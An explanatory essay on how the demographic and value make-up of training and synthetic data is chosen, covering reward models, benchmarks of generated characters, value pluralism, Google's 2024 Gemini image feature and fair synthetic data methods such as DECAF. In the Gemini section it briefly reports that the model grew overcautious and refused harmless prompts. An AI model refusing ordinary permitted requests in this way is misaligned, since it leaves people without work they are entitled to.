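# Representing disagreement about values in training data and synthetic data

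## How training data comes to carry a view of society

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its developers assemble a very large body of examples, the training data, and adjust the model until its output resembles them, rather than writing its knowledge and manners into it by hand. Whoever assembles the examples also decides, often without meaning to, which people appear in them, what those people do for a living, which opinions they voice and how often. People who disagree about what a good society looks like have reason to disagree about those proportions too.

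For a long time, developers mostly gathered text that other people had written for other purposes, which made it easy to overlook the view of society in their training data. Developers now have models write much of this data on request, so someone has to decide what to ask for or accept whatever the model produces.

### From collected text to a trained model

Training runs in stages, each starting from the model the previous one produced. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents every stage for six models, which the team released with their data and code. In pre-training, developers feed the model web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages, and adjust it to better predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). This stage takes most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge. Four of the six models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens.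 Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection, about 1.9 trillion tokens for the largest model, with more long documents, worked reasoning and instructions. Post-training then turns a program that continues text into one that answers people and carries out tasks.

Developers begin selecting data in pre-training. The K2 Team ran three automatic quality classifiers over 7.75 billion web documents, assigned each document to a tier by its highest score, and built training sets from the upper tiers. The top tier held about 980 billion of the 6.75 trillion tokens. A filter like this reflects somebody's idea of good writing. The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists quality filters among the places where developers' values enter a model implicitly.

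Post-training uses different material. A demonstration pairs a prompt with a good answer, and in supervised fine-tuning developers train the model to reproduce such answers. To produce preference data, an annotator (a person who labels, rates or compares examples) sees one prompt with two or more candidate responses and marks the better one. Where a task has a checkable result, such as a program that must run, software can score each attempt instead. The K2 Team trained its largest model this way in areas that included web search and scientific reasoning. Software cannot check whether an inheritance tax is fair, so the training signal for that question still has to come from somebody's judgment.

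To train a language model on comparisons, many developers first build a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. At first its scores are more or less random. Developers give it pairs of responses that an annotator has compared, and if it scores the rejected response higher, or the preferred one only slightly higher, they adjust it to raise the preferred response's score relative to the other. After many thousands of pairs, it can score responses that no annotator has seen. The language model then writes large numbers of responses, and developers adjust it towards the ones that score well. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same pairs, making preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less so.

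A reward model gives each response a single number. If six annotators in ten prefer response A and four prefer B, the model learns to score A somewhat higher, but it retains no information about who the four were or why they preferred B. Annotators also don't always apply their own standards. Ziems and colleagues note that a project manager or a client who commissioned the work often chooses which values to prioritise.

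### Models that write the data

Synthetic data consists of training examples produced by a model or a program rather than collected from people or events. It was first used mostly to protect privacy, for instance to share realistic medical records without exposing any patient. Van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023), in *Beyond Privacy*, described how the user of a generator fitted to real records can also choose the makeup of the population it produces, for example by making it older or younger than the original. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, concludes that there is no simple way to grade such data by how well it represents a population, so people grade it by what it achieves for a particular purpose. Grading it this way still requires somebody to choose the purpose.

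By 2026, model-written text had become a main ingredient of pre-training. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the *K2-Horizon* corpus are synthetic. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for another model family, some 6.5 trillion of them made by rephrasing selected web documents. One reason for using synthetic text is a shortage of web text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) estimates that the text available on the web would cover only around a tenth of what the next generation of the largest models could use. *It's All Training* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which models are trained entirely on synthetic text generated from some 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

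Much of this material is mathematics and code, where it matters little which people appear, but people appear even there. The K2 Team generated 8.1 million tutoring dialogues about mathematics problems, and in 5.1 million of them it gave the teacher a random persona, which described an invented person's profession, skills, hobbies and location. The team also says that it uses synthesis to "re-balance the training distribution" towards chosen domains.

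Models now also stand in for annotators. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) built preference data without any human judgment. One model, prompted with a random persona, wrote the user's side of a conversation and then two candidate responses to the final message. A second model compared the responses 32 times, in shuffled order, and its majority vote decided the label. Each example cost one to two cents, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human one, so $400 bought either 307 human comparisons or roughly 39,000 synthetic ones about helpfulness. At every budget where they trained on both, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data. Given these prices and results, many developers will choose the cheaper source, where all 32 votes come from one model. The votes agreed with their own majority about 90% of the time, which measures the judge's consistency.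 Banerjee and colleagues caution that this does not establish that people share its preferences.

### A thousand stories about doctors

Suppose a developer asks a model for a thousand short stories about a doctor's working day and gives no details about the doctor. The doctor is a woman in 640 of the stories and a man in 360. In 810 stories the doctor works in a big-city hospital, in 30 the doctor works in a village, and in only 12 is the doctor over sixty. (These numbers are invented.) Each doctor needed a name and a workplace, and because the prompt didn't supply them, the model used its defaults.

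The developer can even out the sexes, match a country's medical register, or ask for more village doctors because rural clinics will use the model. Each option sets a target distribution, meaning the shares the dataset should show for a stated use. Leaving the stories unchanged is also a choice of shares, because every dataset has some, and a model will learn from 640 and 360 just as it would from 500 and 500. Checking the stories one at a time will not help, because the shares are a property of the whole set and no single story is wrong. Ziems and colleagues write that staying passive in the face of such choices "only endorses the status-quo". Here the status quo is the shares the generator happened to produce, which may not match any existing society.

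*K2-Horizon* reports a harmless case of the same thing. When the team had a model write programming exercises, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji. The team noticed and deleted the phrase. A tendency to favour one kind of doctor is harder to notice, and once it is noticed, people will not agree on how to correct it.

For *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, write 9,600 narratives about people in 15 occupations, including doctors. The prompts gave a job and a level of education but no gender. They did this at four points in training. Compared with the pre-trained model, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after a last stage on checkable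 tasks. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, women appeared more often than in the US workforce. Carpenters and mechanics stayed overwhelmingly male throughout. The researchers use the labour statistics as a reference distribution and say explicitly that they do not regard it as a target.

They also searched the fine-tuning data for the cause but did not find it. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male. So word counts in the training data will not always predict what the model writes, at least for this mid-sized model and these English prompts.

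The connection is much clearer when researchers control the mixture themselves. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They built eleven datasets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and trained three models on them through five different sequences of post-training. A model that mirrored a 70/30 dataset would side with the larger group on 70% of the questions where it sided with either. On questions whose content the training had covered, all five sequences instead exaggerated the imbalance. On new questions the models moved in the same direction, though less, and the effect levelled off at lopsided mixtures. Letting the model reason before it answered brought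 its answers back close to the proportions in the data. The set-up is artificial, since one majority answer stands for a whole group, but it shows that a modest surplus in a dataset can become a larger one in a model's answers.

The training stage at which an imbalance enters also matters. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that the stances a model expresses on topics such as abortion settle during supervised fine-tuning, and that later preference training on two popular datasets hardly changes them. Liu and colleagues similarly found that preference training on balanced data barely changed a lean the model had acquired in fine-tuning, while a second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed it.

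### Three separate questions

A developer creating stories about doctors has to decide what share of the doctors should be women. The share among today's doctors is useful information, but it doesn't determine what the stories are for. The developer also has to decide whose views count. Patients, doctors, the public of the country where the model will run, and paid annotators are all candidates, and they will not all want the same thing. Their answers then have to be combined. If half of those consulted want 50% women and the other half want 70%, the average is 60%, which neither group asked for, while choosing one group's figure disregards the other's. Any procedure that turns many judgments into one result is an aggregation rule, and different rules can turn the same judgments into different datasets.

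Arguments about fair training data often treat whom to consult and how to combine their answers as a single question. A developer can consult the right people and still combine their answers badly, or apply a sound voting rule to a group that should not be making the decision.

### Disagreement, pluralism and relativism

A survey can establish that people disagree about values. Some of this disagreement goes away once people agree on the facts or on what a question means. The rest is normative disagreement, which is about what is good, right or fair. Survey results do not explain why it remains, and philosophers have given incompatible explanations.

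One account of disagreement about values is that somebody is mistaken. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called this outlook monism and spent much of his career opposing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Isaiah Berlin*, monism assumes that every genuine question has one true answer, that a dependable path leads to it, and that all the true answers fit together. Berlin's view, value pluralism, is that there are many genuine values and that they conflict. Liberty can conflict with equality, and mercy with justice, even when nobody has misunderstood either value. Berlin added that such values have no common measure by which to weigh them in the abstract, and that no general procedure resolves their conflicts.

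Berlin insisted that his pluralism was not relativism, though it can sound like it. His example of a relativist is someone who likes white coffee, meets someone who likes it black, and concludes that neither preference is better. Applied to ethics, that attitude would make human sacrifice a matter of taste. A pluralist holds that some values have a claim on all human beings, including those who rank other values above them. *A–Z miscellany of information and opinion*, a collection of notes on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's website, calls this position "objective pluralism", the view that values are several, rooted in human nature, and not relative to a period or a society. There may be 72 of these values, or 122, with a smaller number essential to any decent society.

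Leo Strauss and Arnaldo Momigliano rejected the distinction because they thought Berlin's pluralism amounted to relativism. The encyclopedia entry questions one of Berlin's arguments, that relativism would make other people's values incomprehensible, since a person can understand a taste for black coffee without sharing it. It also points out that a person could accept that values are plural without accepting that they are objective, because these are separate questions.

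Monists, relativists and pluralists would approach the thousand doctors differently. A monist will keep looking for the correct share of women. A relativist may say only that different shares are right for different communities. A pluralist can say that a dataset faithful to the present profession and a dataset that shows girls a career open to them each serve a real value, and that more of one may mean less of the other. Berlin's own examples of such conflicts include social commitment against the disinterested pursuit of truth. The pluralist can also reject some datasets outright, such as one that presents slavery as a lifestyle. Wanting to represent several views doesn't depend on Berlin being right, because a monist who is unsure which answer is correct also has a reason to include more than one.

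Pluralism does not determine what share of the training data each view should get, though. In conflicts of values, Berlin wrote, "The concrete situation is almost everything." A person making one decision can use that advice, but a developer has to set the shares in advance for a model that will be used in a great many situations.

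## Why no statistic settles what the data should show

A developer generating a thousand fictional doctors has to decide how many should be women. The developer can look up the share of real doctors who are women, but several other figures are just as easy to find, and finding a figure doesn't justify matching it in the data. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) works out what a justification would have to include.

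They asked each of six language models 30 times to create a CEO in the United States, without specifying the character's gender. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and the share would be 50.0% if women and men simply counted as two equal categories. Someone could also hold that fiction doesn't need to match any particular share. All six models exceed all three figures, but the choice of figure would matter for a model that made 42% of its CEOs women, because that would be too many by the first figure and too few by the other two.

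Zheng and colleagues write about judging a model's output, but a developer who commissions stories as training data faces the same choice. However, Liu and colleagues found that models can exaggerate a modest surplus in their training data, so the shares in the stories may have to differ from those the model should produce.

### References, comparators and targets

A reference distribution is a measured description of some population. The 33.0% from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the 49.8% from United Nations population estimates are both references. A comparator is any distribution that someone compares a model's output with. The 50.0% is a comparator but not a reference, because it was not measured from any population. A target is a comparator that someone has adopted as the standard for a stated use.

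Let q(a) be the share of a model's characters who fall into category a, for a given place and job. Running the model many times gives an estimate of q, and a statistical office supplies a reference distribution, P_ref. Neither determines the target distribution, P*, which is what the data should show. A formula for the distance between two distributions doesn't determine P* either, because it works equally well with any pair. Zheng and colleagues call this the missing-target problem.

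The share of women among real chief executives depends on which executives are counted. *Should AI Reflect Us as We Are or as We Wish* (Silk, 2024) puts it at about ten percent for Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States. The 33.0% covers a different set of executives, so both figures can be accurate.

The established definitions of fairness in machine learning don't help either. Zheng and colleagues review thirteen of them and find that each constrains decisions about existing people. Equality of opportunity, for instance, could require a bank to approve equal proportions of the men and the women who would repay a loan. Applying that definition requires real applicants, each with a known gender and a fact about whether they would repay. When a model invents an executive, there is no true gender to check its output against.

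Researchers who audit models often use labour statistics without calling them a target, as Gadhia and colleagues did with their occupational stories. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, compared more than 1.5 million workers invented by four models with US workforce figures, which they treat as a "descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal". Women are 23% of American chefs, but they made up 59% to 100% of the chefs invented by each model. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, compared generated portraits with census data on occupations, places and surnames, and left it to public institutions to say what would be fair. Audits like these measure how far a model's output is from a statistic, but they don't establish whether it should be closer.

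### Four decisions behind a target

Zheng and colleagues hold that a target rests on four commitments, each depending on the ones before it. The evaluator first states what is being distributed and for what use. On their account, repeated generation distributes the possibility of appearing as a chief executive in some depicted society, rather than actual jobs, and a group that is missing across thousands of stories gets none of that possibility. The use they have in mind is ordinary writing set in a present-day place, as opposed to reconstructing the past, writing for a particular audience or simulating a workforce. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one observation, which here is one main character per text.

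An evaluator who finds a statistic that fits the prompt still has to name the population behind it, say what makes somebody a member, and explain why it matters for this use whether those people appear. Zheng and colleagues accept residents, because the prompt names a place and the place identifies the society in the story. They don't accept current job-holders for the same use, because who becomes a chief executive today depends on schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination, and the 33.0% figure can't be used to separate the influences that should carry over into fiction from those that shouldn't. A developer who wants to simulate the labour market can still use the figure if they declare that purpose.

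Knowing whose representation counts does not yet give a percentage. For that the evaluator needs a rule for dividing weight. Equal-person weighting gives every member of the chosen population the same weight, so a category's target is its share of the population:

P*(a) = (residents in category a) / (all residents)

The job does not appear in this formula, so the target is the same for nurses and chief executives unless someone defends a reason for treating jobs differently. Equal-category weighting instead gives each of K categories a share of 1/K, whatever its size. Changing the list of categories affects the two rules very differently. Suppose a country of 1,000 people has a census that first lists Christians as one group and later lists Catholics (400) and Protestants (300) separately.

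| Group | Residents | Equal-person target | Equal-category target, three groups listed | Equal-category target, four groups listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 700 | 70% | 33.3% | 50% (25% Catholic, 25% Protestant) |
| Muslim | 200 | 20% | 33.3% | 25% |
| No religion | 100 | 10% | 33.3% | 25% |

Splitting Christians into Catholics and Protestants raises their combined equal-category target from a third to a half, although nobody has moved or converted. Their equal-person target stays at 70%, now divided into 40% Catholic and 30% Protestant. Under the three-group list, equal-category targets also give each person without a religion seven times the weight of each Christian.

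Real classifications make the effect larger. The Canadian source that Zheng and colleagues use has 13 racial and ethnic categories, so equal weighting would give Japanese Canadians, who are 0.27% of the population, the same 7.7% share as the 73% who belong to no visible minority. For Egypt, where 95% of people are Muslim, the source lists seven religious categories, and equal weighting would assign 71% of Egyptian characters to the five that have almost no members there. Someone could still defend equal categories for a particular purpose, such as ensuring that a picture book shows every listed group, but they would also have to defend the list.

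Other rules need more detail before they produce any shares. Anyone applying "make sure minorities are visible" must still decide which groups to include, how visible to make them, and who gets the remaining places. A rule to correct data for past injustice also needs more detail.

The last commitment is measurement. Zheng and colleagues use counts of residents as a stand-in for the society in the story, and they acknowledge that residence can differ from citizenship or cultural belonging. The categories also have to fit. Equal-person weighting assumes everybody falls into exactly one category, but van der Linden and colleagues point out that a worker can belong to several races in US labour statistics, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. An evaluator then needs another rule for dividing one person among several categories. Zheng and colleagues gave no score where they found no source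 that matched what the texts could express. They could score religion in 11 of 12 places, sexual orientation in six, and race or ethnicity in five.

### From a gap to a charge of unfairness

Once all four decisions are made, an evaluator can compute the distance between a model's characters and the target. Calling that distance unfair requires two more assumptions. The first is that the further the make-up of a model's characters is from the ideal target, the one that would survive a full examination of every alternative, the less fair the model is. The second is that the distance an evaluator can compute is close enough to the distance from that ideal target.

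There is good reason to doubt that distance measures unfairness. Shares leave out how a text portrays people. When Gadhia and colleagues stated the character's gender in the prompt, every stage of post-training made the stories about men more varied in content. Stories about women became somewhat more varied after supervised fine-tuning, but after the later stages they were not significantly more varied than at the start. A count of women and men would not show this difference. The measure also does not account for how often a model mentions an attribute. A model that states a character's religion in every story gets the same score as one that states it in one story out of ten, if the stated religions occur in the same proportions.

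The premise that the computed distance is close enough relies on three substitutions. A finite set of texts stands in for everything the model would write, official counts stand in for the society depicted, and the few targets someone has examined stand in for all defensible targets. Adding texts reduces the sampling error but doesn't address the other two substitutions. Zheng and colleagues don't claim to have examined every alternative, so they report distances from their target without judging whether a model is fair.

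### AP-Bench

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark, AP-Bench, to see how much the choice of comparator matters. Six models wrote 51,840 texts in English about doctors, nurses, engineers, teachers, chief executives and cleaners in 12 places, from Brazil and Nigeria to England and Wales. Each model wrote 30 texts for every combination of place, job, text format and type of prompt. Half of the prompts didn't mention demographics. The other half required the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without specifying what they should be.

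They measured distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no category in common. To compute it for q and P, one takes the midpoint m = (q + P)/2 and then

JSD = ½ Σ q(a) log₂[q(a)/m(a)] + ½ Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/m(a)]

A model whose American chief executives are all women scores about 0.31 against residents and 0.46 against actual chief executives.

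On the prompts that required all four attributes, the models scored between 0.508 and 0.606 against resident populations, averaged over race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Chance doesn't explain these scores, because even with samples this small, a model that drew its characters in exact proportion to the population would score no more than about 0.033.

Sexual orientation contributed most. The models scored between 0.776 and 0.933 on it, which is possible only if, on average, fewer than a quarter of the characters whose orientation could be scored were heterosexual. The surveys behind the targets found that between 94% and 98% of people were. When the prompts left demographics out, the models almost never mentioned race, religion or orientation, and only gender occurred often enough to score. Asking for a character's orientation may itself suggest that an unusual answer is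 wanted, and Zheng and colleagues warn against treating these results as the models' spontaneous habits.

They then replaced the resident population with equal categories and rescored the same texts. The score for a single combination of place, job, format and attribute moved by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model. The models' overall scores moved much less, because increases and decreases cancelled out. For example, GPT-5.6's overall score fell from 0.561 to 0.493, while its individual scores moved by an average of 0.355. With a pass mark at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, the swap changed whether between 12.8% and 40.0% of the combinations passed, after weighting. Part of the movement comes from lists like the Egyptian one, where one group makes up nearly everyone and equal categories are an extreme alternative.

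Comparing the same characters with people who hold the same jobs has a similar effect. In a smaller test on gender in the United States, an all-female set of nurses was much closer to the nursing workforce than to the resident population, while the reverse was true for an all-female set of engineers. A developer who reports only the overall distance could make the same stories look better or worse by changing the comparison group.

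### Where a critic can refuse the argument for residents

AP-Bench scores are only as good as the argument for measuring against residents. That argument starts from the claim that a pattern of absence matters even in fiction. A critic could accept this claim and still deny that proportions matter. If the point is that no group should be missing from a role, a minimum would be enough, and a set in which 30% of executives are women might pass as easily as one in which 49.8% are. To justify a specific percentage, Zheng and colleagues also need to give each resident equal weight and assume that one character can stand for a whole category of residents. They accept that there is no target without a defended rule for dividing weight.

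One can also reject the claim that "in the United States" makes residents the relevant population. Zheng and colleagues adopt it as a premise and concede that the phrase doesn't entail it. They say the relevant population could instead be citizens, the intended audience, speakers of a language or the people who will use the system. For stories about Nigeria written for a British classroom, it could be Nigerians or the pupils. A prompt for a doctor serving an impoverished district adds another population, and the framework has no general rule for combining several.

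The rejection of job-holders is harder to assess. The prompt contains both "United States" and "chief executive", so there has to be a reason why the place should select a population and the job should not. The workforce's unjust history is not enough, because borders, migration and citizenship rules shaped the resident population too, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that living in a country makes somebody part of the society in the story, while holding a job is one of that society's outcomes. This will satisfy readers who already think of the story as a picture of the society, but it has little force for someone who thinks stories about executives should give readers a true idea of who executives are. Silk supports the latter view by arguing that people who come to believe women hold far more of the top jobs than they do may not notice the bias that keeps women out. Zheng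 and colleagues can accommodate this view, since they allow a target based on job-holders if somebody first defends reflecting the workforce as a purpose. The dispute is then about what the stories are for, and more accurate labour statistics will not resolve it.

The step from equal weight to one target for every job looks the weakest. AP-Bench doesn't cover age, but if it did, the same reasoning would set a target in which about a fifth of American chief executives are children. Anyone would exclude children because a child cannot run a company. Once the ability to do the job counts, though, a critic can ask why training and experience don't count as well. Zheng and colleagues allow a target based on the people qualified for a role, if someone defends it separately. But qualifications depend partly on schooling and opportunity, so this compromise brings back some of the history they wanted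 to keep out.

So the argument supports 49.8% only for someone who accepts all of these steps. It is a stronger objection to using job statistics without giving a reason, because a critic who rejects every step still needs a reason for the 33.0%.

### Letting users choose

If nobody can show which target is right, perhaps the developer shouldn't pick one. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) gives the choice to the user. Someone who wants portraits of doctors can request equal groups, the proportions of a country or of the world, or a mixture of their own. For targets based on statistics, a language model looks up the figures and reports its sources and confidence. The system then divides the images among more specific prompts, without changing the image model. If a group's target share is 20%, for example, ten out of 50 images come from a prompt that names the group.

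Nizam and Davis tested this on four image models with 36 prompts, 30 for occupations and six for descriptions such as "a smiling person". In their main model, the second lightest of six skin types made up 69% of the images for high-status jobs, and the two darkest together made up less than 2%. With equal groups as the target, these shares became 27% and 30%. To measure the error, they grouped skin tones into light, medium and dark, and added up the squared differences between each group's share and one third. Across all 30 occupations, the error fell from 0.129 to 0.030. The best earlier method lowered it to 0.086, and two others raised it to 0.378 and 0.335 because asking for dark skin changed the images a lot, while asking for light skin barely changed them. On the other three image models, the new method cut the average error by 69% to 91%.

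These results show that a user can move a model a long way towards a chosen mixture. They don't show whether the mixture is a good one, as Nizam and Davis state. As a stress test, they asked for high-status professionals who were 80% Black, and 43 of 50 images fell into the darkest skin type. Someone could use the same control to leave a group out, which they name as a possible misuse. Users also request mixtures in the racial and ethnic categories that statistics use, but the evaluation measures skin tone, and neither determines the other.

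A larger difficulty is that most people who ask for a picture of a doctor will not specify a population. For occupations, Nizam and Davis used worldwide statistics in these cases where they were available. For "a person suspected of a crime" or "a smiling person", the language model was supposed to find no reliable figures, and the system fell back on an equal share for each of the six skin types. Users can replace this fallback, but until they do, the target depends on how the scale divides up skin colour. Equal shares of the ten tones on the Monk scale, which Nizam and Davis use as a check, might not produce the same mixture. A developer building training data can leave even less of this choice to users, since the data determine how the model behaves for people who express no preference. And a user who wants a single picture can't receive a distribution, because the shares appear only across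 many users, none of whom chose them.

Besides developers and users, the people depicted can also judge how images should portray them. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with three disability communities in the Global North and South to train models that score images by how each community wants to appear. The scores agreed with the communities' own ratings significantly better than widely used image metrics did. Developers can use such scores to learn which portrayals a community would welcome, but not to decide how many of the doctors in a dataset should be disabled.

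Public authorities could set targets too, though in the United States they would face legal obstacles. Mucher and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court has called it "patently unconstitutional" to adjust the representation of individuals to mirror the proportions of the surrounding community. Requiring an AI company to meet demographic targets might also count as compelled speech, which the Constitution permits only under strict conditions. Mucher and colleagues argue that measuring a model's output and publishing the result is easier to defend legally.

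### Google's image generator in February 2024

Google's Gemini app publicly showed the problem with using one answer for every prompt. Google added pictures of people to the app in early February 2024 and switched them off about three weeks later. Silk recounts that users who asked for German soldiers in 1943 received people of several ethnicities in Nazi uniform, and that a request for a medieval British king went wrong in the same way. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note that the tool's responses had offended users and shown bias, which he called "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, 2024).

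Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". These included prompts that specify the person, such as "a Black teacher in a classroom", and prompts that set the person in a particular cultural or historical context. Over time the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and had begun refusing harmless prompts.

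Raghavan justifies showing a range of people by pointing to the audience. That is sensible for an unspecified dog-walker, who could be almost anyone. A request for soldiers of 1943 asks for a historical reconstruction, so the picture should reflect the people who served, wherever the user lives. Zheng and colleagues reject current job-holders as the standard for ordinary stories, but the purpose of this request justifies the equivalent historical standard. When a prompt specifies the person, as with the teacher, there is no proportion to set. A better percentage would not have repaired the feature, because no single mixture suits all three requests. Google needed a way to tell which kind of request it had received before it applied any mixture.

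## Data that shows the world as it is or as it should be

Someone who asks for a picture of German soldiers in 1943 wants to see the past as it was. A bank that trains a model on decades of its own loan decisions may want data that shows lending as it should be, because the model will help make new decisions and the old ones may have been unjust. One proposal is to train on corrected records that keep most of the information in the old files but remove the injustice.

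### The argument for changing the records

The argument that developers should change records of past decisions before training on them has three premises: the records reflect injustice, a model trained on them reproduces their patterns, and a model that affects people's lives should not pass injustice on.

Records can reflect injustice in two ways. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups who reoffend equally often, while the police arrest one of them much more often for the same crime. The arrest figures then misrepresent how the groups behave. In other cases the record is accurate and the injustice came earlier, as when an applicant knows less mathematics because they went to a bad school. Correcting the arrest figures makes them more accurate, but raising the applicant's mathematics score would make it less accurate, so that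 change needs a different justification.

There is good evidence that models reproduce the disparities in the records they are trained on. Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023), in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, used Adult, a set of US census records in which 30% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000 a year. They trained a model to predict who earns that much and compared the shares of men and women it placed above a cut-off. The gap averaged 0.198, or about 20 percentage points, over 101 cut-offs. It was also 0.198 when they trained on an uncorrected synthetic copy of the records, so replacing real people with invented ones doesn't remove a disparity by itself.

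Whether a model should reproduce the gap depends on what the model is used for, as with any target. A lender who offers women smaller loans because of the gap may be adding to the injustice.

Even the lender could leave the data unchanged and instead adjust the trained model, move its cut-offs or stop using a model. In *Synthetic Data*, a report commissioned by the Royal Society, Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022) give a practical reason for starting with the data. An organisation can train many models on one corrected dataset, whereas correcting each model separately may lead it to treat fairness inconsistently. They also warn that the correction introduces new risks of error, and they advise testing any final tool on real data.

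### Two beliefs about what lies behind the records

To correct a record, a developer needs some belief about what it should have contained. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities on which someone would like to base a decision (the "construct space") from the measurements they have (the "observed space"). A college may want to admit people with intelligence and perseverance, but it sees only test scores and survey answers. Since nobody can inspect the construct space, any claim about how well the measurements reflect it is an assumption.

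One such assumption is "what you see is what you get". Let d(p, q) be the true difference between two people for the task at hand, and d̂(p, q) the difference between their records. The assumption is that for every pair of people

|d(p, q) − d̂(p, q)| ≤ ε

where ε is small. The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is about groups. Whatever the records show, the underlying quality has nearly the same distribution in each group:

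W(Gᵢ, Gⱼ) < ε for every pair of groups

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match another.

A person can hold "we're all equal" as a factual belief, or as a decision to treat groups as equal because the differences between them come from circumstances nobody chose, such as the local school. Friedler and colleagues note that the mathematics is the same either way, but better measurements could refute only the factual belief.

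The choice of assumption matters because no method is right under both. If the records are accurate, it is fair to give people with similar records similar results, and forcing equal results across groups is unfair to the better-prepared group. If the groups are equal but the records misrepresent them, treating similar records alike carries that distortion into the results, and equalising results across groups avoids it.

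Suppose a company's managers have rated 1,000 job applicants as suitable or unsuitable. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Rated suitable, with a degree | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Rated suitable, without a degree | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Rated suitable, all applicants | 300 (50%) | 120 (30%) |
| **Target if the records are trustworthy** | 300 (50%) | 120 (30%) |
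| **Target if the degrees are trustworthy but the ratings are not** | 300 (50%) | 150 (37.5%) |
| **Target if the groups are equal** | 300 (50%) | 200 (50%) |

Someone who thinks the records accurately show who is suitable will leave them alone, while someone who thinks the groups are equally suitable will raise the share of Group B rated suitable to 50%. A smaller change is also possible. The managers rated graduates from both groups alike but rated Group B lower among people without a degree. A person who suspects the managers but trusts the degrees would raise the share of Group B non-graduates rated suitable from 20% to 30%, which adds 30 suitable applicants. If they also think that Group B had a worse chance of going to university, they have a reason to raise Group B's share further.

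Requiring the same rate for both groups doesn't determine what that rate should be. Putting both groups at 50% assumes that the managers underrated Group B. If they overrated Group A instead, both groups should be at 30%. A developer who wants to keep the total number of suitable applicants at 420 would put both at 42%.

### How developers make fair synthetic data

Resampling is the simplest method. The company could add copies of Group B's suitable applicants until there are as many as the 280 unsuitable ones, so that 50% of the group is suitable. Krchova and colleagues call such data "naively fair", because the groups are equal within the dataset but a model trained on it can still treat them unequally.

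Van Breugel and van der Schaar explain the problem with an even simpler method, which is to copy the records and assign everyone's group at random. In the hiring example, about 42% of each group would then be suitable, so the data looks fair. But 60% of graduates and 24% of everyone else are still suitable, and a model will learn this. Group A has far more graduates among real applicants, so the model gives Group A an average 48% chance of being suitable and Group B an average of 33%. The gap between the groups is 20 points in the original records, about zero in the training data, and 15 points when the company uses the model.

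For this reason, *DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) defines fairness with two distributions. P′ is the distribution of the training data, and P is the distribution of the people the model is used on. P′ is fair with respect to P and a chosen fairness rule if the best possible predictor trained on P′ satisfies the rule when applied to P. The shuffled hiring data passes if P is the shuffled data itself, but fails if P is the real applicants.

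The definition refers to the "best possible predictor" because people who download public datasets may care only about accuracy, so the publisher wants data on which the most accurate model is also fair. The definition doesn't guarantee fairness if a model is badly trained or used on a population other than P, and van Breugel and van der Schaar concede that a publisher doesn't always know where people will use a model.

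DECAF, the method that comes with this definition, starts from a diagram of which variables cause which. In the hiring records, arrows might run from group to degree, from degree to rating, and from group directly to rating. DECAF trains a small generator for each variable, which produces a value from the variable's causes and some random noise. A second network learns to distinguish the generated records from real ones, and the generators improve until this is difficult. To create a new applicant, DECAF generates the group first, then the degree, then the rating.

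Removing an influence happens at this last stage and needs no retraining. To remove the direct effect of group on rating, DECAF gives the rating generator a stand-in for the applicant's group, while the finished record keeps the real one. Which arrows have to go depends on the fairness rule:

- Under *fairness through unawareness*, a model may not use the group itself. Removing the arrow from group to rating is enough.
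- Under *demographic parity*, a model must give each group favourable predictions equally often. The arrow from degree to rating has to go as well, because among real applicants a degree is a clue to the group.
- Under *conditional fairness*, the groups must have equal results among people who match on some accepted explanation. If the company accepts degrees as an explanation, that arrow can stay.

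Demographic parity therefore produces records in which a degree is unrelated to suitability. An employer who believes the degree matters for the work would consider those records misleading.

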